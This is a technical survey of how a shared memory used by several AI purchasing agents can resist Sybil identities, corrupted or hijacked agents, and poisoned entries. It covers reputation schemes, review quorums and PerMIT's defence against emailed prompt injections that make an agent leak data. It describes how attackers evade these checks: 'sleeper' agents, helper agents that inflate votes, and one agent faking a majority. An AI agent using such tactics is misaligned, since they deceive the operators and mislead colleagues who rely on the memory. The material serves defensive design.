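| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in false identities accepted per attack edge | √n × log n | log n |
| False identities accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges beyond which the limit no longer holds | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false identities to outnumber honest ones | About 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

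A protocol that requires n > 3f fails earlier, when there are half as many false identities as honest ones. At ten false identities per attack edge, that takes about 50,000 attack edges. Yu and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can push the number of false identities per attack edge below a constant, so f always grows with the number of honest people the attacker can deceive.

The limits hold only if attack edges are scarce and the honest network is "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk has nearly the same probability of ending at any given node as a very long one. Yu and colleagues tested three real networks with up to nearly a million nodes and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough.

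### Communities that look like attackers

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related methods. All four effectively ranked nodes by how closely they were connected to the verifier's own community. An honest person in another community can therefore look like a false identity, because few links connect either one to the verifier's community.

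To measure this, the researchers took a network of 512 honest nodes and rearranged its links until only five joined its two halves. They attached 256 false identities through 40 links. As the halves separated, the chance that a method ranked a random honest node above a random false one fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy was also lower where community structure was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. An attacker who knows the network can do more damage by choosing links close to the verifier.

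Alvisi and colleagues cite later measurements suggesting that real social networks are not fast mixing after all, and that people accept requests from fake accounts more often than the methods assume. SybilLimit's usual preparation removes nodes with fewer than five links. This makes networks mix faster but can exclude many honest users. In a network of Wikipedia editors, it removed over 85% of the nodes.

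On RenRen, a Chinese social network, false accounts each linked directly to many honest users instead of forming a separate cluster. Alvisi and colleagues consider this attack devastating. When they simulated it on a Facebook network, all five methods they tested ranked a random honest node above a random false one only 34% to 49% of the time. Two simple checks, for rejected friend requests and for friends who don't know one another, had caught more than 98% of the false accounts on RenRen. But an attacker could avoid both by having the false accounts befriend each other.

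Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller goal, in which each honest user identifies a trustworthy community around itself instead of classifying the whole network. This would suit a shared memory that needs some reliable observers but doesn't have to admit everyone. The network would have to link the people or companies behind the agents, because agents can link to each other as easily as an attacker can create identities. Small groups would still need a stricter defense, since three false identities are too many for six honest agents to tolerate.

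### When one agent starts three helpers

The company that runs the seven purchasing agents is also the authority that issues their identities, so an outsider can't register. But if the company lets agents start sub-agents to share their work and gives each sub-agent its own key, agents can create new voters.

Suppose each of the seven agents has a different principal, the buyer in the purchasing department it acts for. Agent 3 starts three helpers, and all four report that the unsafe supplier is certified. The helpers may just be repeating a claim that agent 3 put in their instructions.

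There are now ten agents writing reports, four of them corrupted. All four corrupted agents belong to the same buyer, so there are still seven principals, one of them corrupted.

| Rule | Counting by agent | Counting by principal |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching reports confirm a claim | Agent 3 and one helper confirm the false claim | The false claim has one supporter and stays unconfirmed |
| Majority, if only agents 1 and 2 have also checked | "Certified" wins by four to two | "Not certified" wins by two to one |
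| Protocol that needs n > 3f | Fails, because 10 is less than 12 | Holds, because 7 is more than 3 |
| Protocol that needs n > 2f | Holds, but fails if agent 3 starts two more helpers | Holds however many helpers agent 3 starts |

Helpers can cause problems even when every agent is honest. If all seven agents start three helpers each, the file has 28 registered writers. Once the helpers finish their tasks and stop, only the seven agents can still answer, so a rule that requires a majority of registered writers can never be met. Counting by principal avoids this problem too.

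The drawback is that some useful reports no longer add to the total. If agent 2 sends one helper to check the certifier's register and another to telephone the certifier, the helpers may make separate observations, but they count as one supporter. This is the right result if the company fears that agent 2 itself is corrupted, because agent 2 could have written both reports. If two helpers of the same agent disagree, the memory can show the conflict and count neither report.

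The company also has to decide whom to treat as a principal. All seven agents work for the same company, so treating the company as the principal would leave only one vote. Treating each buyer as a principal protects against a corrupted agent or a buyer's hijacked account, but not against someone who controls the company's whole system. Under this rule, agents 3 and 4 would share a vote if one buyer ran both.

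The software that starts a helper should record the helper's principal, because agent 3 could otherwise name someone else's principal. Even then, more than one running program may use the same credential. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same valid credential and inflate a vote. Allowing only one report per principal on each question would prevent the extra votes.

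*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes workflows that identify an agent only by its position, so any program that answers at the right point passes for the expected agent. In the 45 recorded runs it examined, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the new attempt reached the same destination. A corrupted agent may not need extra identities if a language model counts the answers. In the attack in *MAD-Spear* (2025), one agent's message imitates the format of several agents' answers, which leads the other agents to treat a wrong answer as the majority view. Code that counts signed reports would count that message as a single report.

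### Identity schemes for open communities

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides agent systems into those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Several organisations could agree on how many votes each one gets in a shared memory. In an open environment where nobody knows who the members are, counting votes by principal requires a way to identify the principals.

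Most of the recent proposals are ways to show on whose authority an agent acts. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several, including extensions to existing website login protocols, identifiers that link an agent to an accountable party, and signed permissions for payments. In its own design, an organisation's agents share overall limits on what they may do. A shared memory could similarly give all of a principal's agents one vote between them.

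*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would have each agent act through a legal entity called an A-corp, which avoids the question of whether two programs are "the same" agent. Every action would carry a signature that investigators could trace to the A-corp and its human principal, which would help them assign blame for a false entry. The proposal would limit one person's votes only if that person could not set up many A-corps, or if the memory counted the people behind the A-corps.

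*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proves that an attacker cannot impersonate a registered agent without forging a signature. It treats the mass creation of new, individually valid identities as a separate attack, which only the cost of registration limits. The proof therefore protects agent 2 from impersonation but does not bound f.

The best evidence on open registration comes from ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger without a central operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, users registered almost half of all agents in batches of up to 182, and the top 1%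 of accounts held 58.5% of the agents.

The registry's main rule against self-promotion bars owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the account address, so an owner can rate them from another account. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer. Based on shared funding, they flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as likely Sybil identities.

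These percentages are estimates, since the researchers had no list of who owned the accounts. Strangers could share a first funder if they bought their first coins from the same exchange, and a careful attacker could fund each account from a different source. Registration records can also mislead. One platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Treating everything Nookplot registered as one principal could merge thousands of separate customers, but one person can vote thousands of times if every address counts as a principal.

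Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal, grouping accounts by shared funding or verified identity, but they have not built or tested this. Other standards are also at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents had reached final status.

In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), Johnson proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents share. New identities start with a minimum voting weight, so m new identities have at most m times that weight. If the minimum were a tenth of a trusted agent's weight, 61 newcomers could outvote six trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that an attacker could create thousands of agents at almost no cost, and that making newcomers wait does little to stop a patient one. Johnson therefore calls for limits on how fast anyone can create identities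 and for registration costs that fall on the operator. Johnson simulated other parts of the protocol with 100 agents but left the detailed study of Sybil attacks to later work.

Personhood credentials could provide a firmer basis. Such a credential shows that its holder is a unique human, ideally without revealing which one. If every agent had to present its owner's credential, a person running a thousand agents would still have only one vote. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents whose owners have died, requires every agent to have a human owner. Without a personhood check, an agent could evade this rule by naming another agent, or a new account of its own, as the heir. With the check, the rule would be only as reliable as the check is at keeping out increasingly capable agents.

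Even a perfect personhood check would only count people, and the supplier could ask five employees to lend it their credentials. All five would be real, unique people, but they would be repeating the same company's claim. The memory would need a record of their employer to count them as one principal.

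## Weighing writers by their record

Counting by principal stops one buyer from voting many times, but it gives a careless agent's report as much weight as a careful agent's. A reputation system weights each writer by how its past entries turned out. Readers can then ignore writers whose weight is below a threshold, or add up the weights of all the writers who support a claim.

Such a system needs feedback on whether each past entry was right. Agent 5 learns within days whether a delivery came on time, but it learns whether a certificate is genuine only if it asks the certifier, and an unsafe brake part may go undetected until it fails. If agents rate entries as right because they believed them, a false entry that they believed improves its writer's reputation.

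### EigenTrust with three agents

The best-known rule comes from file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another and some hand out fakes. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina give more weight to the ratings of users who themselves have a good reputation. Each user's reputation therefore depends on the reputations of others, and a short calculation finds them all together.

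Suppose the supplier file has only three writers, and each has checked some of the others' entries. A rater's score for another writer is the number of right entries minus the number of wrong ones, or zero if that is negative. The rater's trust is then divided in proportion to its scores:

| Rater | What it found | Scores | How it divides its trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2: 9 right, 1 wrong. Agent 3: 3 right, 1 wrong | 8 and 2 | 80% to agent 2, 20% to agent 3 |
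| Agent 2 | Agent 1: 9 right. Agent 3: 2 right, 1 wrong | 9 and 1 | 90% to agent 1, 10% to agent 3 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 1: 5 right. Agent 2: 5 right | 5 and 5 | 50% to each |

Every agent starts with a third of the total reputation and passes it on in these proportions. Agent 1 receives 0.9 × ⅓ from agent 2 and 0.5 × ⅓ from agent 3, which makes 47%. Agent 2 gets 43% and agent 3 gets 10%. If we repeat this step with the new numbers, the shares soon settle at 45%, 42% and 13%.

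Each rater has a fixed amount of trust to divide, so it can't raise a friend's score by reporting a million successes. But Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the division loses information, because a writer with a bad record and one the rater has never dealt with both get zero.

Now suppose agent 3 starts a helper, as in the previous section, and the two give all their trust to each other. Agents 1 and 2 still pass a little reputation to agent 3 in every round, and none of it comes back. In the end the pair holds all the reputation in the file.

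EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted peers, a few participants whom the designers trust from the start. In each round, a fixed share a of all reputation goes to them, whatever the ratings. If **t** is the list of reputations, C the table of trust shares and **p** the list of pre-trusted peers, the update is

**t**(next) = (1 − a) Cᵀ **t** + a **p**

The table shows where the reputations settle:

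| Situation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings, nobody pre-trusted | 45% | 42% | 13% | – |
| Honest ratings, agent 1 pre-trusted, a = 0.2 | 51% | 37% | 11% | – |
| Agent 3 and helper collude, nobody pre-trusted | 0% | 0% | 100% between them | |
| They collude, agent 1 pre-trusted, a = 0.2 | 37% | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| They collude, agent 1 pre-trusted, a = 0.5 | 61% | 24% | 10% | 5% |

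Raising *a* weakens the colluders but also makes the ratings matter less. The choice of pre-trusted peers matters even more than the value of *a*. If the company had chosen agent 3, the colluding pair would again end up with all the trust, for any *a* above zero. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

In simulations, EigenTrust worked well against attackers that always sent fakes. When 40% of users colluded in this way, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% were fake with EigenTrust. Honest users' mistakes caused much of the remaining fakes.

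Attackers that behaved well some of the time did more damage. In a network of 53 honest users and 20 attackers, fakes rose to 28% of downloads when the attackers sent real files half the time. Attackers were even more efficient when some sent only real files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only fakes. They then got about 5,000 fakes accepted for every 500 real files they supplied, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker sent both. In the supplier file, one agent could similarly write only correct prices and rate agent 3 highly.

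### Scores that an attacker can copy

EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is a *symmetric* reputation function, meaning that its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the writers' names. An average star rating is also symmetric. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no symmetric function can be Sybil-proof.

A copying argument makes the result plausible. Suppose agent 2 has the best score in the file. Agent 3 registers a fake twin for every writer and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals do. The file now has two identical halves, and the ratings don't distinguish agent 2 from its twin. A symmetric function must therefore give both the same score, so agent 3 controls an identity that ties with the best honest writer. The only symmetric functions this attack can't exploit are useless ones, such as a rule that gives everybody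 the same score.

A Sybil-proof score therefore has to start from someone the attacker can't copy, such as the reader itself or a pre-trusted peer. But this isn't enough. In the table above, agent 3 doubled its reputation from 11% to 22% by adding one helper, even though agent 1 was pre-trusted. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe the same weakness in personalised PageRank, a closely related method. The attacker needs only one false identity, with strong links between the two in both directions.

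Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof, based on paths and flows through the network of ratings. The standard example is the maximum-flow rule, which treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most trust that could flow from the reader to the writer. With agent 1 as the reader, agent 3 can receive 2 units directly and 1 through agent 2, for a total of 3. Agent 2 can receive 8 units directly and 2 through agent 3, for a total of 10. If agent 3 creates a helper and rates it at 1,000, agent 3's score stays at 3, because all the trust that reaches the pair must come through the same two pipes. The helper's score can't exceed 3 either.

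This protects each score but not their sum. Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can still benefit from many identities with modest scores. With a hundred helpers at 3 units each, agent 3 could bring 300 units to a false claim, compared with at most 10 from agent 2. If the memory adds up supporters' weights, it should therefore compute a single flow to all of them at once, so that they share the 3 units. Flow-based scores also differ from reader to reader, so the file can't show a single reputation for each writer that all readers should use.

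### The influence limiter

Agent 3 can also earn its 3 units honestly and then use them for a lie. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, limit the damage this can do. Their influence limiter tracks how each rating changes the system's prediction for a particular reader. When the reader later finds out the truth, the system works out whether the rating improved or worsened the prediction. The limiter caps the harm a writer's next rating can do at the good the writer's past ratings have done plus a small starting allowance.

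The operator decides the largest total damage, c, to accept from an attacker with up to n identities, and gives each identity a starting allowance of c/n. Suppose the file holds predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, of whether deliveries will be on time, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. With c = 0.1 and n = 10, each identity starts with an allowance of 0.01.

Agent 2 is new and correctly reports that a delivery will be on time, while the prediction stands at 0. Its entry moves the prediction only to 0.01. When the delivery arrives on time, agent 2 gets credit for the improvement of 0.01, and its allowance rises to 0.02. If every later entry is equally useful, the allowance keeps doubling, and agent 2 has full influence from its eighth entry. The memory has used the equivalent of only 1.3 of the first seven entries.

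An attacker can build up influence in the same way and then lie. After six useful entries, the seventh can do up to 0.64 of damage, but the first six have already done 0.63 of good, so the net damage is at most 0.01, the starting allowance. This limit holds for any proportion of honest writers, even if most writers are corrupted. Repeating what the file already predicts adds no influence, because it doesn't change the prediction.

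The number of doublings explains how much honest information the system loses. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss for each honest writer grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that no method with the same protection can do fundamentally better. A reader needs many ratings to tell an informed writer from a lucky guesser, and has to restrict both until it has them. Resnick and Sami conclude that a useful system can't resist an unlimited number of identities, since it would have to discard everything honest writers contribute.

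The bound applies to net damage and treats all errors alike. Six good delivery forecasts would therefore offset one lie about brake parts unless the operator weighted safety errors much more heavily. Resnick and Sami also measure only the immediate effect of a rating, so the bound doesn't cover the further damage a false entry can do by leading the system to misinterpret later ratings.

### What newcomers pay

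The low starting allowance penalizes honest newcomers for what attackers might do. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable when anyone can change names freely.

In the model, strangers meet in random pairs and decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one does, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

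When names are permanent, players cooperate because others would punish them for cheating. But if players can change names freely, they can cheat and return as newcomers. The solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with occasional cheating from established players until the newcomers have a record of their own. Players then lose more by starting again under a new name than they gain by cheating.

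Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than this one. The average gain per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. Players who stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) lose about 5% of the full gain to the dues, and players who stay for four lose 14%. A memory that gives each short-lived helper agent a fresh reputation would therefore lose more useful information than one whose writers stay for years.

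An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich attackers may keep poor newcomers out. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that a person can obtain only once in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, so other members know the holder has only one such name but not who the holder is.

The company that runs the supplier file already knows its principals and can attach reputations to them. An agent then can't escape a bad record by restarting under a new name, and a new agent doesn't have to start without a record. However, the record may be a poor guide to an agent that now runs on a different model.

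### Readers that check for themselves

A reader that can test some entries itself doesn't need to trust most of the writers. *Adaptive Collaboration in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and colleagues, models honest players that share a billboard with players that may behave arbitrarily. Each honest player wants to find a good object among many, some of which are bad. It can consult the billboard, probe an object to learn its true value, and post the result for the others.

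Even a simple strategy works in this setting if each player may recommend only one object. Suppose five of the seven agents are corrupted, and agent 2 has found a reliable packaging supplier and recommended it. The corrupted agents can recommend at most five bad suppliers. If agent 5 places a small trial order with each recommended supplier in turn, it wastes at most five orders before it reaches the good one. The strategy works even when most agents are corrupted because agent 5 treats recommendations only as suggestions for what to test, not as evidence. But each false identity can add another wasted order, and the strategy works only if a trial order shows whether a supplier is good.

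If agent 5 has to make many such choices, it can learn whose suggestions to test first. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, designed a method for this, aimed at services that recommend news stories or files. (Yu also worked on SybilLimit.) Each reader keeps its own trust score for every voter, starting at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It adds up the trust of the voters behind each object. If an object reaches a total of 1, the reader chooses it. Otherwise it picks an object at random.
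2. If a randomly picked object turns out to be good, any of its voters that have no trust yet share 0.5 between them, and then the trust of all its voters doubles.
3. If the chosen object is bad, whatever the reason for choosing it, the trust of all its voters halves.
4. If an object that had reached a total of 1 turns out to be good, nothing changes.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 both vote for a packaging supplier that agent 5 picks at random, and the supplier turns out to be good. Each voter's weight doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. When they next vote for the same supplier, their votes total 1 and agent 5 follows them. If they are wrong, both fall back to 0.25. If they are right, they gain nothing, because agent 5 already had enough help. This second rule prevents a corrupted writer from collecting trust by voting for things that everyone already knows to be good.

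Yu and colleagues explain why a trial period would not achieve the same result. A false identity could vote for ten good objects, pass the trial and immediately start cheating. Those ten votes wouldn't have helped the reader, because the system ignores votes during the trial. Rewarding whoever votes first also fails, because attackers can rush to vote for objects that will obviously become popular. The influence limiter seems vulnerable to the same attack, since it also gives credit to whoever changes the prediction first.

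DSybil guarantees that the total number of bad objects a reader ever chooses grows at most in proportion to D × log M. Here M is the largest number of corrupted identities that vote on any one object, and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest voters who together cover a large share of the good objects, say 60%. Yu and colleagues prove that no other method can achieve slower growth.

Suppose half of all objects are good, two honest voters cover 60% of those, and at most five honest voters vote on any one object. The formula then allows an expected 160 bad choices in total with a thousand corrupted voters on each object and 293 with a million, so a thousandfold increase in corrupted voters less than doubles the loss.

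Someone who reads 20 news stories a day can tolerate 160 bad ones over a year, but a company that buys brake parts can't accept even one bad choice. In an experiment based on a year of votes from the news site Digg, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each story had up to ten billion false voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. If the reader had already used DSybil for a month when the attack began, 4% were bad. The method also needs quick and correct feedback after every choice, and honest voters who share the reader's standards and stay long enough to earn trust. Doubling how long honest voters stay helps far more than doubling their number.

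Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, also considers users who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user.

### Finding a reliable minority

An operator may want to sort a whole collection of entries rather than help one reader choose. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study this problem for crowdsourcing, where a manager pays many workers to rate items. An unknown fraction α of the workers, which may be well below half, is reliable. The others can collude, and they know everything about how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to find the best items and can personally rate a few items.

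The method relies on the reliable workers, who number at least αn out of n, agreeing with one another apart from random errors. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large. If 20% of the workers are reliable, for example, there can be no more than five such groups, and the manager can test each against a few ratings of their own. In practice each worker rates only a few items, so two workers rarely rate the same one. The algorithm therefore estimates the missing ratings for all workers at once, looking for a solution in which many workers have similar preferences.

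The manager's own ratings are needed when reliable workers are in the minority. Without them, attackers could copy the reliable workers' whole pattern of ratings, changing only which items it applies to, and the two groups would look equally coherent. This resembles the problem of false twins, which defeat symmetric reputation functions. A few ratings from outside the crowd make it possible to tell which group is reliable.

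Let β be the fraction of items the manager wants to select and ε the acceptable loss in average quality. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that their method succeeds with 99% probability if, up to constant factors,

- each worker rates 1/(βα³ε⁴) items;
- the manager rates log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither number depends on how many workers there are, but both can be large. If 30% of the workers are reliable and the manager wants the best 10% of items with a loss of at most 0.1, the first number is 3.7 million and the second is several thousand. Steinhardt and colleagues say the first is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows how the work grows in a very large community, but it doesn't give a usable plan for seven agents.

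The underlying idea still works on a small scale. Suppose three honest agents and four corrupted ones have each recorded the certification status of the same 100 suppliers, and the four agree on false answers for 20 of them. A vote would give the wrong answer for all 20. If an employee asks the certifier about 20 suppliers chosen at random, the sample has only about a 1% chance of missing every false answer, so the employee will almost certainly learn which group to believe. If the four lie about only one supplier, a random sample of 20 misses it 80% of the time. The employee should then check the supplier on which the groups disagree, but no disagreement will show if only agent 3 has written about that supplier.

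The theorem also requires reliable workers to make independent errors. If the honest agents run on the same model, the largest coherent group may agree because its members share an error.

### One lie after a hundred true entries

All these guarantees limit an average or a total. Agent 3 could write a hundred correct prices and then one false certificate, and the company would have ordered the unsafe parts before any reputation changed. Even afterwards, agent 3's reputation would hardly change under EigenTrust, since one wrong entry lowers a rater's score for it from 100 to 99. Kamvar and colleagues discuss a user who sends a virus with every hundredth download and say that EigenTrust doesn't address this case.

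DSybil reacts much more strongly. No voter's trust can reach 2, so one bad choice by the reader always brings it below 1. The voter then can't mislead the same reader alone again until it has earned more trust, though the reader has still made that one bad choice.

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies reputation to a memory that several agents share on one user's computer. The system raises an agent's trust score for consistent writes and entries that prove useful, and lowers it for contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. The system also records which agent made each entry and that agent's score at the time.

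Bhardwaj tested three scenarios with ten agents and 200 operations per agent. A Bayesian calculation scored each agent's trust as the share of good evidence in all the evidence so far, starting at 0.67. Agents that behaved well ended at about 0.95, and one that injected false entries from the start ended at 0.05. A "sleeper" that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory entries fell from 0.90 to 0.25, so the system would have blocked it.

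The final score doesn't show how long this took. If each contradictory entry counted equally, the reported figures imply that the first lowered the sleeper's score only from 0.90 to about 0.88, and that it took about 77 to bring the score below 0.3. Until then the sleeper could keep writing, and its entries would rank as high in search results as anyone else's, because the system doesn't yet use trust scores for ranking.

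Bhardwaj also describes a second rule, in which agents start at 1.0 and each signal adds or subtracts a small amount that shrinks as the record grows. Under that rule, an agent at 1.0 with 100 good signals could write more than 80 contradictory entries before the system blocked it. The two rules give similar results here, but the published scores are evidence only for the Bayesian one.

The tests used synthetic entries and scripted behaviour. They support the claim that the score separates agents that lie constantly from agents that don't, but they don't include a writer that lies once or show how well the system would recognise lies in real text. The system could also lower an honest agent's score. If agent 3's false "certified" is the first entry about the supplier, it contradicts nothing, and the system could take agent 2's later "not certified" as the contradiction.

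### A trusted writer that changes hands

An attacker that takes over agent 2 inherits that agent's record, so it doesn't have to earn trust. Until agent 2's reputation drops to reflect the attacker's behavior, the memory gives the attacker more influence than it would give a stranger. Under EigenTrust, a hijacked pre-trusted peer could give its accomplices control of the whole system.

Resnick and Sami's bound still holds in this case but is less reassuring. If agent 2 has done 0.63 of good, the attacker can do 0.64 of damage, and the bound counts only the net loss of 0.01. Yu and colleagues include stolen accounts in their analysis of DSybil and count each one as one more corrupted voter, which barely changes the logarithm. The loss rises more if the stolen account belonged to one of the few voters who covered most of the good objects, which could well happen in a team of seven.

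Forgetting old entries makes a reputation react faster. Suppose the memory blocks a writer when fewer than 70% of its most recent checked entries were right, and a hijacked agent with a perfect record begins to lie every time:

| Entries the memory looks back on | Lies before it blocks the agent |
|---|---|
| 200 | 61 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 |

The shortest record, five entries, can also get an honest agent blocked, because two mistakes are enough. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 2.3% chance of making at least two mistakes in any given set of five entries. Records of any length fail to stop the first lie, and they don't count lies that nobody checks.

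For the supplier file, reputation is most useful where mistakes do little harm and their results soon become known, as with prices and delivery times. It can also help the company decide which agent's entries to spot-check more often. For a safety certificate, a good record shouldn't reduce the number of separate observations the memory requires. Otherwise agent 3 could earn the right to approve a supplier alone by recording a hundred correct prices, which takes almost no effort.

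## Checking entries before they are shared and undoing them afterwards

Reputation systems assign trust to writers, but a shared memory can assign it to each entry instead. Every new entry then starts with no trust, whoever wrote it, and gains trust only when someone checks its text. An attacker who hijacks a respected agent therefore gets no benefit from its reputation. The drawback is that an honest agent's thousandth entry needs as much checking as its first.

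No check will catch every false entry, so the operator also needs a way to withdraw an entry later, along with anything other agents have built on it.

### Keeping unconfirmed text away from the agent

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which the only trusted text is what the user typed and what a reviewer has confirmed word for word. Every email, web page and tool result goes into an untrusted part of the store, which the agent that plans and acts can't read. That agent works with opaque handles, labels that reveal nothing about the text they stand for, not even whether a search found anything.

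Suppose agent 5 has to email the unsafe supplier's certificate number to a colleague, and the number is in a message from the supplier:

1. Agent 5 asks the memory for the number. A second language model, which can search the untrusted text but can't use any tools, looks for it.
2. Agent 5 receives a handle and passes it to the email tool in place of the number.
3. The software around the model pauses the call. It shows a reviewer the exact text behind the handle, where the text came from, what the user asked for and which tool would receive it.
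4. If the reviewer accepts, the software makes a trusted copy of that text for use with that tool, and the email goes out. If the reviewer refuses, nothing is sent.

The reviewer can be the user, a language model or both. If the second model had picked up a hidden instruction instead of the number, agent 5 would not have read it, and the reviewer would have seen it before it reached the tool. A summary of untrusted text is also untrusted, so summarising doesn't bypass the gate. This prevents the laundering that Louck described, unless a reviewer confirms the summary.

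Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design, and they checked the single-user proofs with the proof assistant Lean. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. Second, the agent behaves identically in two runs that differ only in their untrusted text, as long as the reviewer sees the same displays and makes the same decisions. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the reviewer sees. However, a confirmation isn't limited to one purpose or period, so a certificate number confirmed in May could go out again in November, after the certificate had expired, without another review.

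PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction that later makes the agent send private data to an attacker. With an ordinary searchable memory and no defence, the attack succeeded in 0% to 80% of cases, depending on which of four models ran the agent. With PerMIT, the attack never succeeded when a language model reviewed the entries, but the reviewing models also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless text.

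Even when the gate accepted everything, the attack succeeded in at most 10% of cases. Most of the protection in this test must have come from the handles and the second model, so we can learn little from it about how well a reviewer recognises poison. That ability matters much more once agents rely on one another's reviews.

### When enough reviewers have confirmed an entry

In the shared version of PerMIT, each confirmation is signed and also counts as an endorsement of that exact text for that tool. Once N different identities have endorsed an entry, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users no longer have to review it.

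A single rejection freezes an entry's promotion and opens a dispute rather than deleting the entry, because otherwise an attacker could remove true entries. The next k eligible users who need the entry serve as a panel, and the entry is cleared once m of them accept it. In the main setting, k is 31 and m is 20, and 12 rejections remove the entry. Until the dispute is settled, anyone can still use the entry after confirming it themselves.

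A poisoned entry can therefore become shared in two ways. Either it collects N endorsements before anyone objects, or someone objects and the panel wrongly clears it. Jiang and colleagues limit the chance of success in one attempt by adding the two probabilities:

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(X ≥ m − f_s)

Here q is the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison, f is the number of identities the attacker controls, and f_s is how many of those can get onto the panel. X is the number of honest panel members who miss the poison, out of k − f_s. (The original formula allows a different q for each stage.)

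Take N = 10, f = 2, f_s = 1 and q = 0.6, with the panel described above:

- **No objection:** the attacker provides two endorsements, so eight honest reviewers must all miss the poison. The chance is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%.
- **Wrongly cleared:** the attacker provides one acceptance, so at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members must miss the poison. On average 12 would, and the chance of 19 or more is 0.83%.

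The total is 0.90%. The same formula shows what happens with other reviewers and a larger quorum:

| Chance that a reviewer catches the poison | Limit with N = 10 | Limit with N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| 70% | 0.023% | 0.016% |

Doubling the quorum, N, hardly helps, because N doesn't appear in the panel term. Raising the share of poison that reviewers catch from 60% to 70% reduces the limit almost fortyfold, because each honest panel member is then less likely to accept the poison. A very small quorum is still dangerous. If reviewers catch only 40% of poison before a dispute and 60% on the panel, raising N from 3 to 14 lowers the limit from 61% to about 1%.

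The formula assumes that each honest reviewer has a chance q of catching the poison even when all the earlier ones have missed it. This may not hold for reviewers that run on the same model. If they always missed the same entries, eight misses would be as likely as one, and the poison would get through 40% of the time instead of 0.9%. The limit also covers only one attempt. If an attacker submitted 100 different entries, each independently had a 0.9% chance of getting through, and nothing else stopped them, at least one would succeed 59% of the time.

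The seven purchasing agents can't use these settings, because they can't supply ten endorsements. If they required five and one agent were corrupted, a poisoned entry would pass only if four honest reviewers missed it. The chance of that is 2.6% if each reviewer catches 60% of poisoned entries and 0.16% if each catches 80%. No agents would be left to form a panel, so disputes would have to go to an employee.

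### Simulated attackers and communities of 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts to promote a poisoned entry, using nine strategies such as giving up as soon as anyone objected, resubmitting an entry, and reserving identities for the panel. No strategy succeeded more often than the formula allows. The simulations test the protocol and the arithmetic but not the reviewers' accuracy, which the researchers chose. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.4 required approvals, or 38%.

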